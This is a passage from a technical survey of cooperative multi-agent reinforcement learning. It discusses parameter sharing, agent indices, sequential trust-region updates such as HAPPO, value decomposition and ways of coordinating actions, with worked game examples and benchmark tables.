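Amir and colleagues also reversed the procedure, using an algorithm called HetGPS to search for a reward that makes separate networks as useful as possible. HetGPS trains one team with a shared network and another with separate networks in the same simulator, and adjusts the reward's parameters to increase the difference between their returns. Because the simulator is differentiable, the algorithm can calculate how each parameter affects this difference by working backwards through the simulated episodes.

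The inner and outer functions of the reward were both weighted averages, each with its own t, in which an input r has weight proportional to eᵗʳ. This average is the plain mean at t = 0, and it approaches the maximum as t grows and the minimum as t becomes very negative. In Multi-goal-capture, the search started from two plain means and made the inner t positive and the outer t negative, as the theory predicts. It did the same when it started from the opposite signs, with an inner t of −5 and an outer t of 5. After 100 million steps the values averaged 23 and −17. A second family of functions, which raise each input to a power before adding, gave the same pattern.

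The search supports the theory only within a narrow range, because it could adjust just two parameters of a reward that already had the theory's form. Amir and colleagues also make a small error in the underlying mathematics when they describe the weighted average as strictly Schur-convex for every positive t. This is true for two agents but not for three. At t = 5, the efforts (1, 0.3, 0) score 0.973, while the more even efforts (1, 0.15, 0.15) score 0.976.

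### Sharing, identity inputs and separate networks in benchmarks

*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2020) was an early large comparison of separate networks with a shared network that always received the agent's index. It covered nine algorithms and 25 tasks. Averaged over algorithms, sharing gave higher returns in every group of tasks except two-player matrix games, but the averages did not differ significantly, though some individual comparisons did. Sharing helped most where rewards were rare, as in a simulated warehouse whose robots earn a reward only when they deliver a requested shelf. The researchers attribute this to the larger number of episodes from which a shared network learns. They never tested sharing without the index, so the results do not show how much the index contributed.

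Fu and colleagues used MAPPO on ten StarCraft battles to separate the two effects. The table gives the median win rate across six runs for five of those battles.

| Battle (agents) | Shared, with index | Shared, no index | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5m_vs_6m (5)** | 89.1 | 35.3 | 44.4 |
| **3s5z_vs_3s6z (8)** | 84.4 | 42.3 | 37.8 |
| **6h_vs_8z (6)** | 88.3 | 79.9 | 11.4 |
| **corridor (6)** | 100.0 | 92.6 | 82.2 |
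| **MMM2 (10)** | 90.6 | 92.3 | 13.0 |

The shared network with an index did best on every map except *MMM2*. Without the index, the shared network still beat separate networks on seven of the ten maps. In *5m_vs_6m*, where all five allied units are of the same type, the index raised the win rate from 35% to 89%. Separate networks, which can also treat each unit differently, won only 44%, so the pooled experience must have mattered as well. Separate networks performed worst on *MMM2*, even though its ten units are of three types. Each of the ten networks learns from a tenth of the data, and Fu and colleagues suspect that the number of parameters is the problem in larger teams.

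Units of the same type can benefit from different roles. In StarCraft, Hu and colleagues measured differences that emerged between identical units during training. Their method, which regroups agents as they train, outperformed full parameter sharing there.

In football scenarios with small teams, Fu and colleagues found that separate networks often did better than a shared network that received each agent's index. The separate networks won 92% of the time against 80% in an easy counter-attack, 79% against 67% in a drill called "run, pass and shoot", and 53% against 43% in "pass and shoot". The shared network did better at corner kicks, by 27% to 22%, and the two approaches were level in the other two scenarios. Fu and colleagues did not test a shared network without an index here. They advise always including information that identifies the agent, and trying separate networks if the team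 is small.

Giving agents an index can also lower their reward. Tessera and colleagues trained agents on a repeated game that rewards identical actions. A shared network without an index earned the maximum reward of 1.00 with 2, 4, 8 and 16 agents. With an index, the shared network's reward fell from 0.91 for 2 agents to 0.55 for 16, and the reward for separate networks fell from 0.83 to 0.07.

In more recent comparisons, the best choice varies with the benchmark. Kim and colleagues (2026) tested full sharing, without an index, against separate networks on three benchmarks. Sharing did better on level-based foraging, in which agents collect food on a grid, and on SMACv2, a newer version of the StarCraft benchmark. Separate networks did better on multi-agent MuJoCo, in which each agent controls some of the joints of one simulated robot. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative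 Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports similar results with a different algorithm, MAPPO. Sharing was critical in two StarCraft battles, made a mild difference in two particle worlds, and brought no benefit in two MuJoCo tasks. In *CocoRNA* (2026), several agents design an RNA molecule together, each responsible for a part of it. Sharing one policy lowered performance slightly, even though the agents received different observations.

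### How far the theory explains these results

Foraging looks like a counterexample to the curvature theory. When any single agent can collect any food item, agents that all make the same choice collect one item at a time, while agents that spread out can collect several. Amir and colleagues therefore expect agents that behave differently to earn more reward. Kim and colleagues nevertheless found that a shared network did better, and they attribute this to the best strategy being largely the same for every agent.

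The two accounts use "the same" in different senses, one for the agents' efforts and the other for their policy. In the standard version of the game, each agent's observation lists its own position before those of its teammates. A single rule, such as "go to the food that is closer to you than to anyone else", can therefore send agents to different items. Their efforts then differ, as the theory requires, even though they share one policy trained on everyone's experience. A shared policy also produced different behaviour in Multi-goal-capture once the agents could sense each other.

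MuJoCo differs in both respects. In Kim and colleagues' tasks, every agent receives the same global observation, so a shared network without an agent index gives the front and hind legs of a running robot the same action probabilities. The curvature theory does not apply here because it assumes that agents are interchangeable, and a front leg cannot do the work of a hind leg. Amir and colleagues remark that the need for different behaviour is often trivial when agents have different abilities.

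Agents may also need to behave differently because of how the environment works, whatever the shape of the reward, and Amir and colleagues list this as an open question. In *Bridge*, for example, each agent is penalised in proportion to its distance from its goal. These penalties don't reward a division of labour, but the two agents still have to take turns on the bridge. The shared policy did worse there than separate policies, but matched them once Fu and colleagues gave it an agent index.

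## How coordination is lost during training

Agents with separate policies can win the XOR game every time, but they have to learn winning policies in small steps from a random start. Whether they succeed depends on how they update their policies and on what their teammates do during exploration.

### Gradients in the XOR game

Suppose agent 1 chooses 1 with probability p and agent 2 with probability q. If the policies are separate, the expected reward and its derivatives are

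U = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

∂U/∂p = 1 − 2q and ∂U/∂q = 1 − 2p

Agent 1 gains by raising p whenever agent 2 chooses 1 less than half the time. If both agents choose 1 exactly half the time, both derivatives are zero and neither agent can gain by changing its probability alone, although the team wins only half its games. Writing p = ½ + x and q = ½ + y gives U = ½ − 2xy, so the reward rises if the two probabilities move away from ½ in opposite directions and falls if they move in the same direction. This makes p = q = ½ a *saddle point*, a point where the gradient is zero but the reward rises in some directions and falls in others.

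A gradient step of size η multiplies the difference p − q by 1 + 2η, while the average of p and q moves closer to ½. If p = 0.51, q = 0.50 and η = 0.1, the difference grows by 20% per step. After 25 steps, p is 0.98, q is 0.02 and the team wins about 95% of its games. If q had started slightly above p, the agents would have ended up in the opposite roles.

Fu and colleagues prove that separate policies trained by stochastic policy gradient can learn an optimal policy for the game, using a known result that noisy gradient methods escape saddle points. The noise matters because exact gradients keep p and q equal if they start equal, and then move both to ½. In practice, random initial weights and randomly sampled games make p and q differ slightly, and training amplifies the difference.

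Two features of real training slow the escape. First, the network adjusts a score rather than a probability, which multiplies the gradient by p(1 − p). This factor is ¼ for a fair coin but about 0.01 for an agent that chooses 1 in 99% of games, so two agents that both choose the same action almost every time take a long time to separate. Second, MAPPO's objective includes an entropy bonus, which is largest when both agents are fair coins. With a bonus of weight σ, moving the probabilities apart by d changes the objective by about (½ − σ)d². A σ below ½ only slows the growth of the difference, but a σ above ½ makes the fair coins a local maximum.

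With tied parameters, the reward is U = 2p(1 − p) and its derivative is 2 − 4p. The derivative is positive below ½ and negative above it, so every small gradient step moves the shared policy towards p = ½, where the agents win half the time. This point is a maximum for a shared policy, although it is a saddle point when the agents have separate policies.

After a win, the sampled update from the agent that chose 1 raises the shared score in proportion to 1 − p, and the update from the agent that chose 0 lowers it in proportion to p. At p = ½ these updates cancel, so the network learns nothing from winning. After a loss, both agents have chosen the same action, and both updates make that action less likely. If p is above ½, losses with two 1s are more common than losses with two 0s, so p falls. An agent index removes the trap because each agent then has a weight that its partner's updates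 do not change.

### When all agents update at once

When agents with separate policies follow the gradient of a common reward, their combined update is guaranteed to improve that reward only if the steps are small. To learn faster from each batch of data, many algorithms take larger steps within a *trust region*, which limits how far the new policy may move from the old one.

Kuba and colleagues give an example in which such steps fail. Two agents each choose a number, and the reward is r = a₁a₂. Each agent draws its number from a normal distribution with variance 1 and an adjustable mean, so the expected reward is the product of the two means. Agent 1's mean starts at −0.25 and agent 2's at 0.25. Each agent may change its policy by a KL divergence of at most 0.5, which lets it move its mean by at most 1. Agent 1 should raise its mean because agent 2's is positive, while agent 2 should lower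 its mean because agent 1's is negative.

| | Mean of agent 1 | Mean of agent 2 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| **Only agent 1 updates** | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| **Only agent 2 updates** | −0.25 | −0.75 | 0.19 |
| **Both update at once** | 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.56 |
| **Agent 1 updates, then agent 2** | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.94 |

Either step alone would raise the reward, but together they make it nine times worse, because each agent adapts to the policy its partner had before the update. Simultaneous steps would have raised the reward if each agent had moved its mean by less than 0.5. If agent 2 instead updates after agent 1, agent 1's mean is already positive, so agent 2 moves its own mean in the same direction.

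The same problem can grow with the size of the team. MAPPO's clipping with ε = 0.2 gives an agent no incentive to raise the probability of a stored action by more than a factor of 1.2. If ten robots each raise the probability of their stored action from 0.5 to 0.6, the probability of their joint action rises from about 0.001 to 0.006, a factor of 1.2¹⁰ or about 6.2. With 27 agents, the factor is about 137. Keeping the joint ratio of ten agents within 1.2 would limit each agent to a factor of about 1.018, which would make learning very slow.

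### Updating agents one after another

Kuba and colleagues base their remedy on a way of dividing the credit for a joint action. Let Qₘ be the expected reward if the first m agents take given actions and the rest draw theirs from the current policies. Q₀ is then the value of the state and Qₙ the value of the whole joint action. The advantage of the joint action, Qₙ − Q₀, is the sum of the steps in between:

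A(s, **a**) = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ, where gₘ = Qₘ − Qₘ₋₁

This identity, the *advantage decomposition*, holds for any cooperative game and any order of the agents. For example, when two XOR players flip fair coins, the winning joint action (1, 0) has an advantage of ½. Agent 1's share is 0, because choosing 1 does not help while agent 2 flips a coin. Agent 2's share is ½, because choosing 0 after agent 1 has chosen 1 raises the chance of winning from ½ to 1.

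If the agents update in sequence, each can therefore look for actions with a positive share of the joint advantage, given what the agents before it now do. In *HAPPO* (heterogeneous-agent PPO), the agents all learn from the same batch, in a random order that changes each round. Because the old policies generated the batch, each agent corrects for those that have already updated by multiplying each sample's advantage by their new-to-old probability ratios. It then applies the usual clipped objective.

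In the XOR game, suppose agent 1 has just raised its probability of choosing 1 from 0.5 to 0.6. Samples in which it chose 1 now count 1.2 times, and those in which it chose 0 count 0.8 times. The average weighted advantage for agent 2 is then

½ × 1.2 × ½ − ½ × 0.8 × ½ = 0.1

for choosing 0, and −0.1 for choosing 1. These are the correct values against a partner that chooses 1 in 60% of games. Without the weights both averages would be zero, and agent 2 would learn nothing from its partner's change.

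Kuba and colleagues prove that the new reward J(π̄) satisfies

J(π̄) ≥ J(π) + Σₘ [ Lₘ − C · KLₘ ]

Here Lₘ is the expected value of gₘ when agents 1 to m follow their new policies, and KLₘ is the largest KL divergence between agent m's old and new policy in any state. An agent that keeps its old policy contributes zero to the sum, so each agent can choose an update whose term is at least zero, which keeps the team's reward from falling.

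The constant C is 4γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest advantage, or 39,600 times for γ = 0.99. A penalty this large would allow only tiny steps, so the practical algorithms replace it with a fixed limit on the KL divergence (HATRPO) or with clipping (HAPPO). The guarantee applies to the idealised procedure with exact advantages, and only approximately to the practical algorithms.

*Order Matters* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2023) compares bounds on the error in MAPPO's and HAPPO's estimates of the true reward. MAPPO's bound and the gain from an update both grow in proportion to the size of the policy change, so the bound cannot rule out a loss even for tiny updates. HAPPO's bound shrinks roughly with the square of the change as the change gets smaller. With γ = 0.99 and ten agents that each shift a total probability of 0.0001, the bounds are 0.4 times the largest advantage for MAPPO and 0.04 times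 for HAPPO. If each agent shifts 0.01, they are 40 and 36 times, so the difference almost disappears well within the range that PPO's clipping permits.

HAPPO's guarantee also covers only the round as a whole, so one agent's update may undo part of an earlier agent's improvement. Wang and colleagues' algorithm, A2PO, re-estimates the advantage for each agent to account for the updates before it, which gives each update its own guarantee. Collecting new data after each agent's update would also work, but each of the n agents could then use only 1/n of the data.

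Even the idealised procedure may not find the best policy. Kuba and colleagues prove only that it approaches Nash equilibria. In the XOR game, two agents that each choose an action by flipping a fair coin are at a Nash equilibrium, even though they fail to coordinate half the time.

### Sequential updates with a shared network

The proof that the reward never falls requires each agent's update to leave the other agents' policies unchanged. With a shared network, every update changes all of them. In the XOR example, agent 1 moves its probability of choosing 1 from 0.5 to 0.6, but agent 2 runs the same network, so agent 2's probability also becomes 0.6. Agent 2 then correctly learns to choose 0 more often, which pushes agent 1 back towards 0.5.

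In *FP3O*, Feng, Xing and colleagues (2023) trained HAPPO, which updates agents one after another, with one shared network on *3s5z*, a StarCraft battle with eight allied units. They measured how far each agent's policy had moved after its update. Although the trust region is supposed to limit each policy separately, the KL divergence grew through the sequence and was largest for the last agents, whose policies had also been changed by all the earlier updates.

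FP3O, the algorithm from Feng and colleagues, updates agents in parallel instead of in a single sequence. It divides the joint advantage into one part per agent, and each agent first improves its policy on its own part. Each agent then updates again, with weights that reflect how the others changed in the first step. Feng and colleagues prove that the idealised version never lowers the reward, whether or not the agents share parameters. The practical version uses clipping and replaces one of the proof's constraints with a simpler check. Even the idealised guarantee allows the reward to stay low, however. In the XOR game, a shared policy that chooses each action with equal probability satisfies the guarantee if it never changes.

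The table gives median win rates, in per cent, on three StarCraft maps. In the middle column, the agents share all layers except the last.

| Map and method | One shared network | Separate last layers | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5m_vs_6m, HAPPO** | 18.8 | 31.3 | 68.8 |
| **5m_vs_6m, MAPPO** | 81.3 | 87.5 | 62.5 |
| **5m_vs_6m, FP3O** | 93.8 | 93.8 | 90.6 |
| **3s5z, HAPPO** | 87.5 | 0.0 | 90.6 |
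| **3s5z, MAPPO** | 93.8 | 93.8 | 93.8 |
| **3s5z, FP3O** | 100.0 | 96.9 | 100.0 |
| **6h_vs_8z, HAPPO** | 53.1 | 9.4 | 43.8 |
| **6h_vs_8z, MAPPO** | 87.5 | 15.6 | 43.8 |
| **6h_vs_8z, FP3O** | 90.6 | 81.3 | 87.5 |

With one shared network, HAPPO's performance dropped most on *5m_vs_6m*, where the team has only five agents, so smaller teams are at risk too. When agents shared all but the last layers, it dropped most on *3s5z*, where HAPPO's median win rate was zero, compared with 90.6% for separate networks. On *6h_vs_8z*, HAPPO did slightly better with one shared network than with separate ones, perhaps because the pooled data made up for the broken guarantee. Sharing also harmed HAPPO less on simulated robots, where it beat MAPPO on four of six tasks when both used one shared network. FP3O had the best score there in 15 of 18 comparisons, though Feng and colleagues write that it consistently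 outperforms the other methods.

Le and Ta (2026), in *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates*, identify a second weakness, which also affects separate networks. The weight on agent m's samples is a product of m − 1 ratios, which can vary enormously between samples. In their example, an even number of agents choose 0 or 1, and the team earns 1 if at least half choose 1 and −1 otherwise. All agents start with fair coins and learn from the same samples, so they shift towards 1 together and their ratios tend to be large on the same samples. The average weight under the new policies is at least 1.5ᵐ⁻¹/2, which is 19 for the tenth agent. An upper bound on the variance of the estimates depends on this average. In practice the variance can grow more slowly, but it reached about a million when Le and Ta trained HAPPO on a simulated humanoid with 17 agents.

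They fix this by capping the product at 1, which gives the variance a limit that does not depend on the number of agents but introduces some bias. In the XOR example, the weight of 1.2 becomes 1 while the weight of 0.8 stays the same. Agent 2 still moves in the right direction, but it estimates an advantage of 0.05 instead of 0.1 for choosing 0.

Le and Ta tested the capped version, clip-HAPPO, mainly with separate networks. In a side experiment with one shared network on three StarCraft maps, ordinary HAPPO was the least stable method on every map, and some of its runs on *MMM2* did not converge. Clip-HAPPO was stable on all three and competitive with MAPPO. Le and Ta explain that a bad update does more damage under sharing because it changes every agent's policy. They did not test shared networks further, so it remains open whether the cap helps them more generally.

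### Misleading averages over exploring partners

A team can also miss a good joint action because each agent judges its own actions by their average result. The classic example is the *climbing game* from Claus and Boutilier's *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (1998), in which two agents each choose one of three actions and both receive the reward shown in the table.

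| | Agent 2 chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses 1 | Agent 2 chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses 0** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 chooses 1** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1 chooses 2** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best joint action is (0, 0), and the game has no ties and no hidden information. But early in training both agents choose nearly at random. With a random partner, agent 1 earns −6.3 on average by choosing 0, −5.7 by choosing 1 and 1.7 by choosing 2. Agent 2's averages for the same actions are −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Both agents therefore move towards action 2, and the team earns 5 when both choose it.

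From there, once agent 2 reliably chooses action 2, agent 1 can raise the team's reward from 5 to 6 by switching to action 1. Agent 2 can then raise it to 7 by also switching to action 1. The improvement stops at (1, 1), because an agent that switches alone to action 0 makes the team lose 30. This is a Nash equilibrium, four points short of the optimum.

More data would not help, because the averages are already correct for each agent's current partner. Action 0 becomes agent 1's best choice only when agent 2 chooses it more than 73% of the time if agent 2 otherwise chooses 1, or more than 31% if agent 2 otherwise chooses 2. Even a critic with the correct value of every joint action does not remove the problem if each agent's update still averages over its partner's current behaviour.

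The optimum is quite stable once a team has reached it. If both agents have settled on 0 but still pick a random action with probability ε, they keep preferring 0 until ε exceeds about 0.52, when agent 2's average payoff for action 2 becomes higher. Starting near the optimum, or concentrating exploration on promising joint actions, would therefore solve the game. The same averaging over a teammate's random actions explains why several methods failed in Böhmer and colleagues' hunting task when lone attempts were penalised.

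### Exploration with one network for 900 agents

Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied how exploration affects agents that share one Q-network. They placed 900 agents on a 30-by-30 grid, where each agent played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours at every step. Two cooperators earned 1 each and two defectors earned 0 each. If only one defected, the defector earned 1 + D and the cooperator lost D. Each agent's reward was its own average payoff, so the agents had no common reward.

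The network receives the previous actions of the agent and its four neighbours, and estimates the values of cooperating and defecting. Agents choose more randomly at a higher *temperature*, which falls over 95,000 training steps. Weng and Lee measure the strength of exploration, B, as the mean temperature during the first half of this decline. They then stop training and record the share of cooperative actions over 5,000 more steps, averaged over 30 runs.

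Cooperation fell as either B or D increased. With D = 0.25, it stayed relatively high up to B = 0.2 and then declined steadily. Training converged in every case, but the gap between the two estimated values shrank towards zero as B rose. Larger networks, different optimisers and grids of up to 2,500 agents did not change the pattern. When the network also received the current temperature and a signal of training progress, cooperation no longer declined as B rose.

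To test whether sharing was responsible, Weng and Lee divided the agents at random into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. At each level of exploration, they found the largest D at which cooperation stayed above a set criterion. With one network, this threshold fell steadily as exploration increased. With ten networks, it fell at first but partly recovered under strong exploration. Weng and Lee took this as evidence that sharing worsens the loss of cooperation.

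The control supports this only weakly. The criterion was 55% cooperation for the single network but 15% for the groups, because the groups cooperated much less to begin with. A threshold that partly recovers at such a low level of cooperation does not show that grouping protects cooperation. An additional test on greedy agents is also hard to interpret, because the appendix gives its temperature as 1, which would make choices more random than the 0.1 used in the main test.

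The individual rewards also limit what the study implies for teams. In a single round, an agent always earns D more per neighbour by defecting, so learning to defect can be a correct response to its own reward. But cooperating always raises the two players' combined payoff by exactly 1. With a common reward, cooperating would therefore be every agent's best action regardless of what the others did, and exploration could not mislead them as it does in the climbing game.

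### Combining individual values into a team value

The methods so far train policies directly. In *value decomposition*, each agent i instead learns a value Qᵢ for each of its own actions, and training combines these into an estimate of the team's reward, Q_tot. At execution, each agent picks the action with its highest individual value. This works if the individual best choices together form the best joint action, which is the *individual-global-max* (IGM) principle. VDN satisfies it by adding the individual values. QMIX combines them with a function that never decreases when an individual value increases, and QPLEX can represent every team value that satisfies the principle.

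Fu and colleagues prove that no such value-decomposition method can represent the payoffs of the XOR game exactly. If agent 1 values action 1 above action 0, every optimal joint action must have agent 1 choosing 1, so (0, 1) can't be optimal. If both agents value their two actions equally, all four joint actions must be equally good. Either way, the estimate contradicts the payoffs, in which only (0, 1) and (1, 0) win. When Fu and colleagues fitted VDN, QMIX and QPLEX to the payoffs, none reached zero error.

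They conclude that value decomposition fundamentally fails to converge on this game, where the team earns 1 if its two agents choose different actions and 0 otherwise, but a team does not need exact values to choose well. Suppose the data contain all four joint actions equally often. The best fit for VDN is ½ for every joint action, which gives the agents no basis for choosing. A monotone combination like QMIX's can fit the payoffs better by assigning 1 to (1, 0) and ⅓ to the other three joint actions. This badly undervalues (0, 1), but agents that follow it win every game. QPLEX can come arbitrarily close to the true payoffs by assigning one winning pair a slightly lower value than the other.

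If both agents use the same value network with the same input, they have the same highest-valued action. They therefore always match when they follow it, which makes the failure unavoidable. The theorem applies to both shared and separate value networks, but an imperfect fit can help only if the networks are separate.

The misleading averages of the climbing game also affect VDN. With uniformly random data, its best fit is the average reward of agent 1's action plus that of agent 2's, up to a constant, so it recommends (2, 2), which earns 5. The game has a single best joint action, so its payoffs can be represented under the IGM principle, and the error comes from VDN's restriction to sums.

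### Training with dependence and removing it afterwards

*More Centralized Training, Still Decentralized Execution* (Wang, Ye and Lu, 2022) introduces MACPF (multi-agent conditional policy factorisation), which lets agents depend on one another only during training. It trains an auto-regressive policy, in which each agent sees the choices made before its own.

In the XOR game, letting agent 2 condition its choice on agent 1's action removes the saddle point. Let p be the probability that agent 1 chooses 1, and let agent 2 choose 1 with probability q₀ if agent 1 chose 0 and q₁ if agent 1 chose 1. The expected reward is (1 − p)q₀ + p(1 − q₁). When all probabilities are ½, its derivative is ½ with respect to q₀ and −½ with respect to q₁, so agent 2 immediately starts learning to choose the opposite action. Wang and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this training converges to the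 optimal joint policy.

A dependent policy can't run without communication, because agent 2 needs to know agent 1's action. Their second theorem is that for every dependent policy there is an independent one with the same expected return in every state. In their example, two agents play (A, A) half the time and (B, B) the other half. Both pairs are equally good, so always playing (A, A) earns the same return. This applies, one state at a time, the averaging argument for why agents with a common reward seldom need correlated randomness.

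MACPF trains a dependent policy and an independent policy together for each agent. One network produces the independent policy's action scores, and a second network corrects those scores using the earlier agents' actions, which gives the dependent policy. Each agent also has two critics built in the same way. The dependent policies collect all the data, and both kinds of policy learn from it. At execution, agents use the independent policies, without the corrections.

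Wang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a task in which two agents steer a point on a plane towards any of four goals. The point moves only if both agents pick the same direction, and the training objective rewards entropy as well as reaching a goal. Independent policies trained by an earlier method, FOP, learned nothing useful because they could not act randomly and still choose the same direction. The dependent policy learned to reach several of the goals. In the StarCraft and particle-world experiments, MACPF performed better or learned faster than the baselines, and its independent policies reached about the same level as its dependent ones.

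The theorem proves that a good independent policy exists, but training does not always find it. If the dependent XOR players use (0, 1) and (1, 0) equally often, each agent's 0 and 1 earn the same on average in the data. An independent policy that learns from these averages won't favour either action, so both agents keep choosing at random and win half the time. To break the tie, something such as an uneven start must first make one of the two solutions more common.

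The proof also assumes that every agent observes the full state. With local observations, an earlier agent's action can give later agents information as well as help them coordinate. In the example of the light that only robot 1 can see, robot 2 could infer the right charging bay from robot 1's choice during training, and no independent policy can do as well.

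## Ways to make actions depend on each other at execution

MACPF removes the dependence between agents' actions after training because each agent cannot find out which actions the others have sampled. A team can keep some of that dependence if its agents have a radio link or a shared random seed set before deployment. How much it can keep depends on what the agents share during execution.

### A common source of random numbers

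Two robots that start with the same seed can generate the same sequence of random numbers without communicating further, as long as they stay in step. In each XOR game, they can use the next number to simulate a fair coin flip c, which is 0 or 1. If robot 1 plays c and robot 2 plays 1 − c, they win every game and use both solutions equally often. The joint policy is a product of the robots' individual policies for a given c, but averaged over c it is a mixture of two such products, which no single product can match.

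This works only if the robots know which of them is robot 1. If both run the same policy on the same observation and see the same coin, each independently chooses 1 with the same probability p(c). They then win with probability 2p(c)(1 − p(c)), which is at most ½ for every c and therefore at most ½ on average. More generally, the probability that both choose 1 is the average of p(c)², which is never less than the square of the average of p(c). A common coin can therefore make identical agents match more often than separate draws with the same frequencies, but never less often. Two identical taxis can use it to pick the same random destination, but not to ensure that they split up. With an agent index, they can do both.

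Jain and colleagues use a common random stream in SYNC, their method for the two agents that carry furniture. At each step, the agents do the following:

1. They exchange two rounds of messages of 16 numbers each.
2. Each agent computes the probabilities α₁, …, αₘ of m strategies from the second round of messages. All agents use the same function and the same messages, so they get the same result.
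3. The common random stream picks a strategy j.
4. Each agent draws its action from its own policy for strategy j, separately from the others.

The joint policy is then

π(**a**) = Σⱼ αⱼ ∏ᵢ πᵢⱼ(aᵢ)

With two agents and 13 actions each, 13 strategies are enough to represent any joint distribution. In strategy j, agent 1 takes action j and agent 2 samples from its distribution conditional on that action. Larger teams may need far more strategies. In the permutation game, a product policy that always wins is deterministic, so each strategy can cover only one solution. To win every time and use all the solutions, four agents need 24 strategies and ten agents need 3,628,800.

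Sharing the seed takes almost no communication, but SYNC needs messages at every step because the probabilities of the strategies depend on the agents' observations. If those probabilities were fixed, the agents could run without any messages.

Jain and colleagues tested SYNC in simulated living rooms that the agents had not seen in training. They also measured how much probability each joint policy gave to incompatible pairs of actions.

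| | Success rate | Probability of incompatible actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate draws, no messages** | 16.4% | 0.82 |
| **Separate draws after messages** | 32.8% | 0.65 |
| **SYNC, 13 strategies** | 58.7% | 0.31 |
| **Central controller** | 64.8% | 0.08 |

Most of the gain came from the first few strategies. The success rate was 50.2% with two strategies and 56.9% with four.

Part of SYNC's 26-point advantage over separate draws comes from the training objective. Jain and colleagues replaced the usual entropy bonus with a *coordination loss*, which encourages the joint policy to spread its probability evenly over compatible pairs of actions. Without this loss, SYNC succeeded 48.8% of the time, so the common random stream accounts for about 16 of the 26 points. With separate draws, the loss reduced success from 32.8% to 9.9%. If the compatible pairs are those in which both agents take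 the same action, a product policy can satisfy the loss only by making each agent choose uniformly, and the agents then rarely match.

Carrying furniture does not require random behaviour, so SYNC probably helps mainly during training, when agents have to try out different actions and separate draws make them pull in different directions. This would also explain the results with three agents in a simplified grid version, where separate draws never succeeded, SYNC succeeded 57.8% of the time, and the central controller only 35.2%. In an earlier task, where two agents had to coordinate only when they lifted a television, SYNC did not improve the success rate (42.3% against 44.9%).

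### Choosing in order

In an auto-regressive policy, agents sample their actions in turn, and each sends its action to the later agents as an extra input. If all agents have the same information, the chain rule of probability guarantees that a policy of this form can represent any joint policy. Each robot's network still needs only five outputs.

When agents choose their actions in order, they also don't need an agent index. In the XOR game, one shared network can flip a coin if it has received no action and otherwise choose the opposite of the action it received. Fu and colleagues trained a single actor this way, without an index. The agents are distinguished by their place in the order, so the team still needs a way to decide who goes first.

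When agents have only local information, an auto-regressive policy cannot represent every joint policy. In the game with two private bits, both agents must output x XOR y. The first to choose knows only its own bit, so it is right half the time, and the team still wins at most half its games. The order of choosing can also matter. If only robot 1 can see the light that assigns the charging bays, it must act first so that robot 2 can infer its bay from robot 1's action. Fu and colleagues choose a new random order at every training step, reasoning that any order should give the same joint distribution, but this is true only when the agents share their information.

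The main drawback of choosing actions in sequence is the time it takes. Ten robots need ten network evaluations, one after another, and nine broadcasts per step. Zeng and colleagues measured 6 milliseconds per decision for their cable-carrying drones, and at that speed the evaluations alone would take 60 milliseconds. A lost message also leaves every later agent without one of its inputs. If the robots already share their observations and a random seed, each can instead compute the sequence of actions itself and carry out its own. The robots then don't need to send actions, but each has to run the network up to ten times.

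#### Training an ordered policy

Besides the random order, Fu and colleagues use an attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each of its inputs, to combine the agent's observation with the actions it has received. The same network therefore works for any number of earlier actions. The algorithm also trains the first agent alone, the first two together, and so on up to the full team, using the same team reward each time. With n agents, the first agent's term therefore counts n times in the gradient, and the last agent's counts once.

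On *Bridge*, removing the training of partial teams cut the ordered policy's entropy from 0.74 to 0.02, about the same as for separate policies. Entropy was 0.71 without the random order and 0.60 without attention, but these results varied much more between runs. Fu and colleagues call all three techniques critical, but only the training of partial teams was clearly necessary.

In StarCraft and football, the ordered policies found strategies that the factorised ones did not. In one StarCraft battle, two marines stood still and took turns shooting at a single enemy. The enemy runs towards whoever shot last, so it moved back and forth between them until it died. In a football drill with three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper, all three attackers passed the ball before one of them scored, whereas factorised teams took long shots.

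These strategies did not clearly win more often. The ordered policy won 92.7% of the football drills, compared with 90.7% for a shared network with an index. Fu and colleagues also added ordered choice to HAPPO in six football scenarios. The win rate rose from 54.1% to 60.5% in an easy counter-attack and fell from 29.2% to 16.7% in a hard one, but the standard deviations in both were above 35 points. In the other four scenarios, the two versions were within four points of each other. Fu and colleagues say that ordered policies learn more slowly, especially in large teams, and recommend them mainly for finding varied behaviour.

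#### Feedback from later agents

Having the agents choose in order can remove the misleading averages of the climbing game. If agent 2 sees agent 1's action and learns the best reply, agent 1 earns 11 by choosing action 0 and at most 7 with either other action, so the best joint action is also the easiest to find. However, agent 1 may abandon action 0 before agent 2 has learned to reply well.

In *Backpropagation Through Agents*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier ordered methods give an agent no feedback on how later agents react to its choice. They write each action as a function of the agent's weights and random noise, so that changing the weights changes the action and, through it, the probabilities of later agents' actions. Their theorem adds this effect to the usual policy gradient as a "peer learning" term. The resulting algorithm, BPPO, combines this gradient with PPO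 and updates the agents in reverse order.

The theorem counts the reaction of later agents twice, because the ordinary gradient already weights each of agent 1's actions by the team's reward, which includes the effect of agent 2's reaction. Suppose agent 1 draws a₁ from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1, agent 2 draws a₂ from a normal distribution with mean a₁, and the reward is a₂ − 1.5a₁. The expected reward is −0.5μ, so the correct derivative with respect to μ is −0.5, which the ordinary term gives. The peer learning term adds 1, so the total is 0.5 and the update would move agent 1 in the wrong direction. Gradients through actions can replace the ordinary term, but only if they also include the direct effect of a₁ on the reward.

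BPPO nevertheless did well when Li and colleagues compared it with MAPPO, HAPPO and an ordered version of MAPPO, with separate networks and five runs per task. On nine maps from SMACv2, BPPO matched or slightly exceeded the best of the others. It had a large lead on two simulated robots, each divided among six agents. In full five-a-side football, no method reached a positive average return, though BPPO's was still improving.

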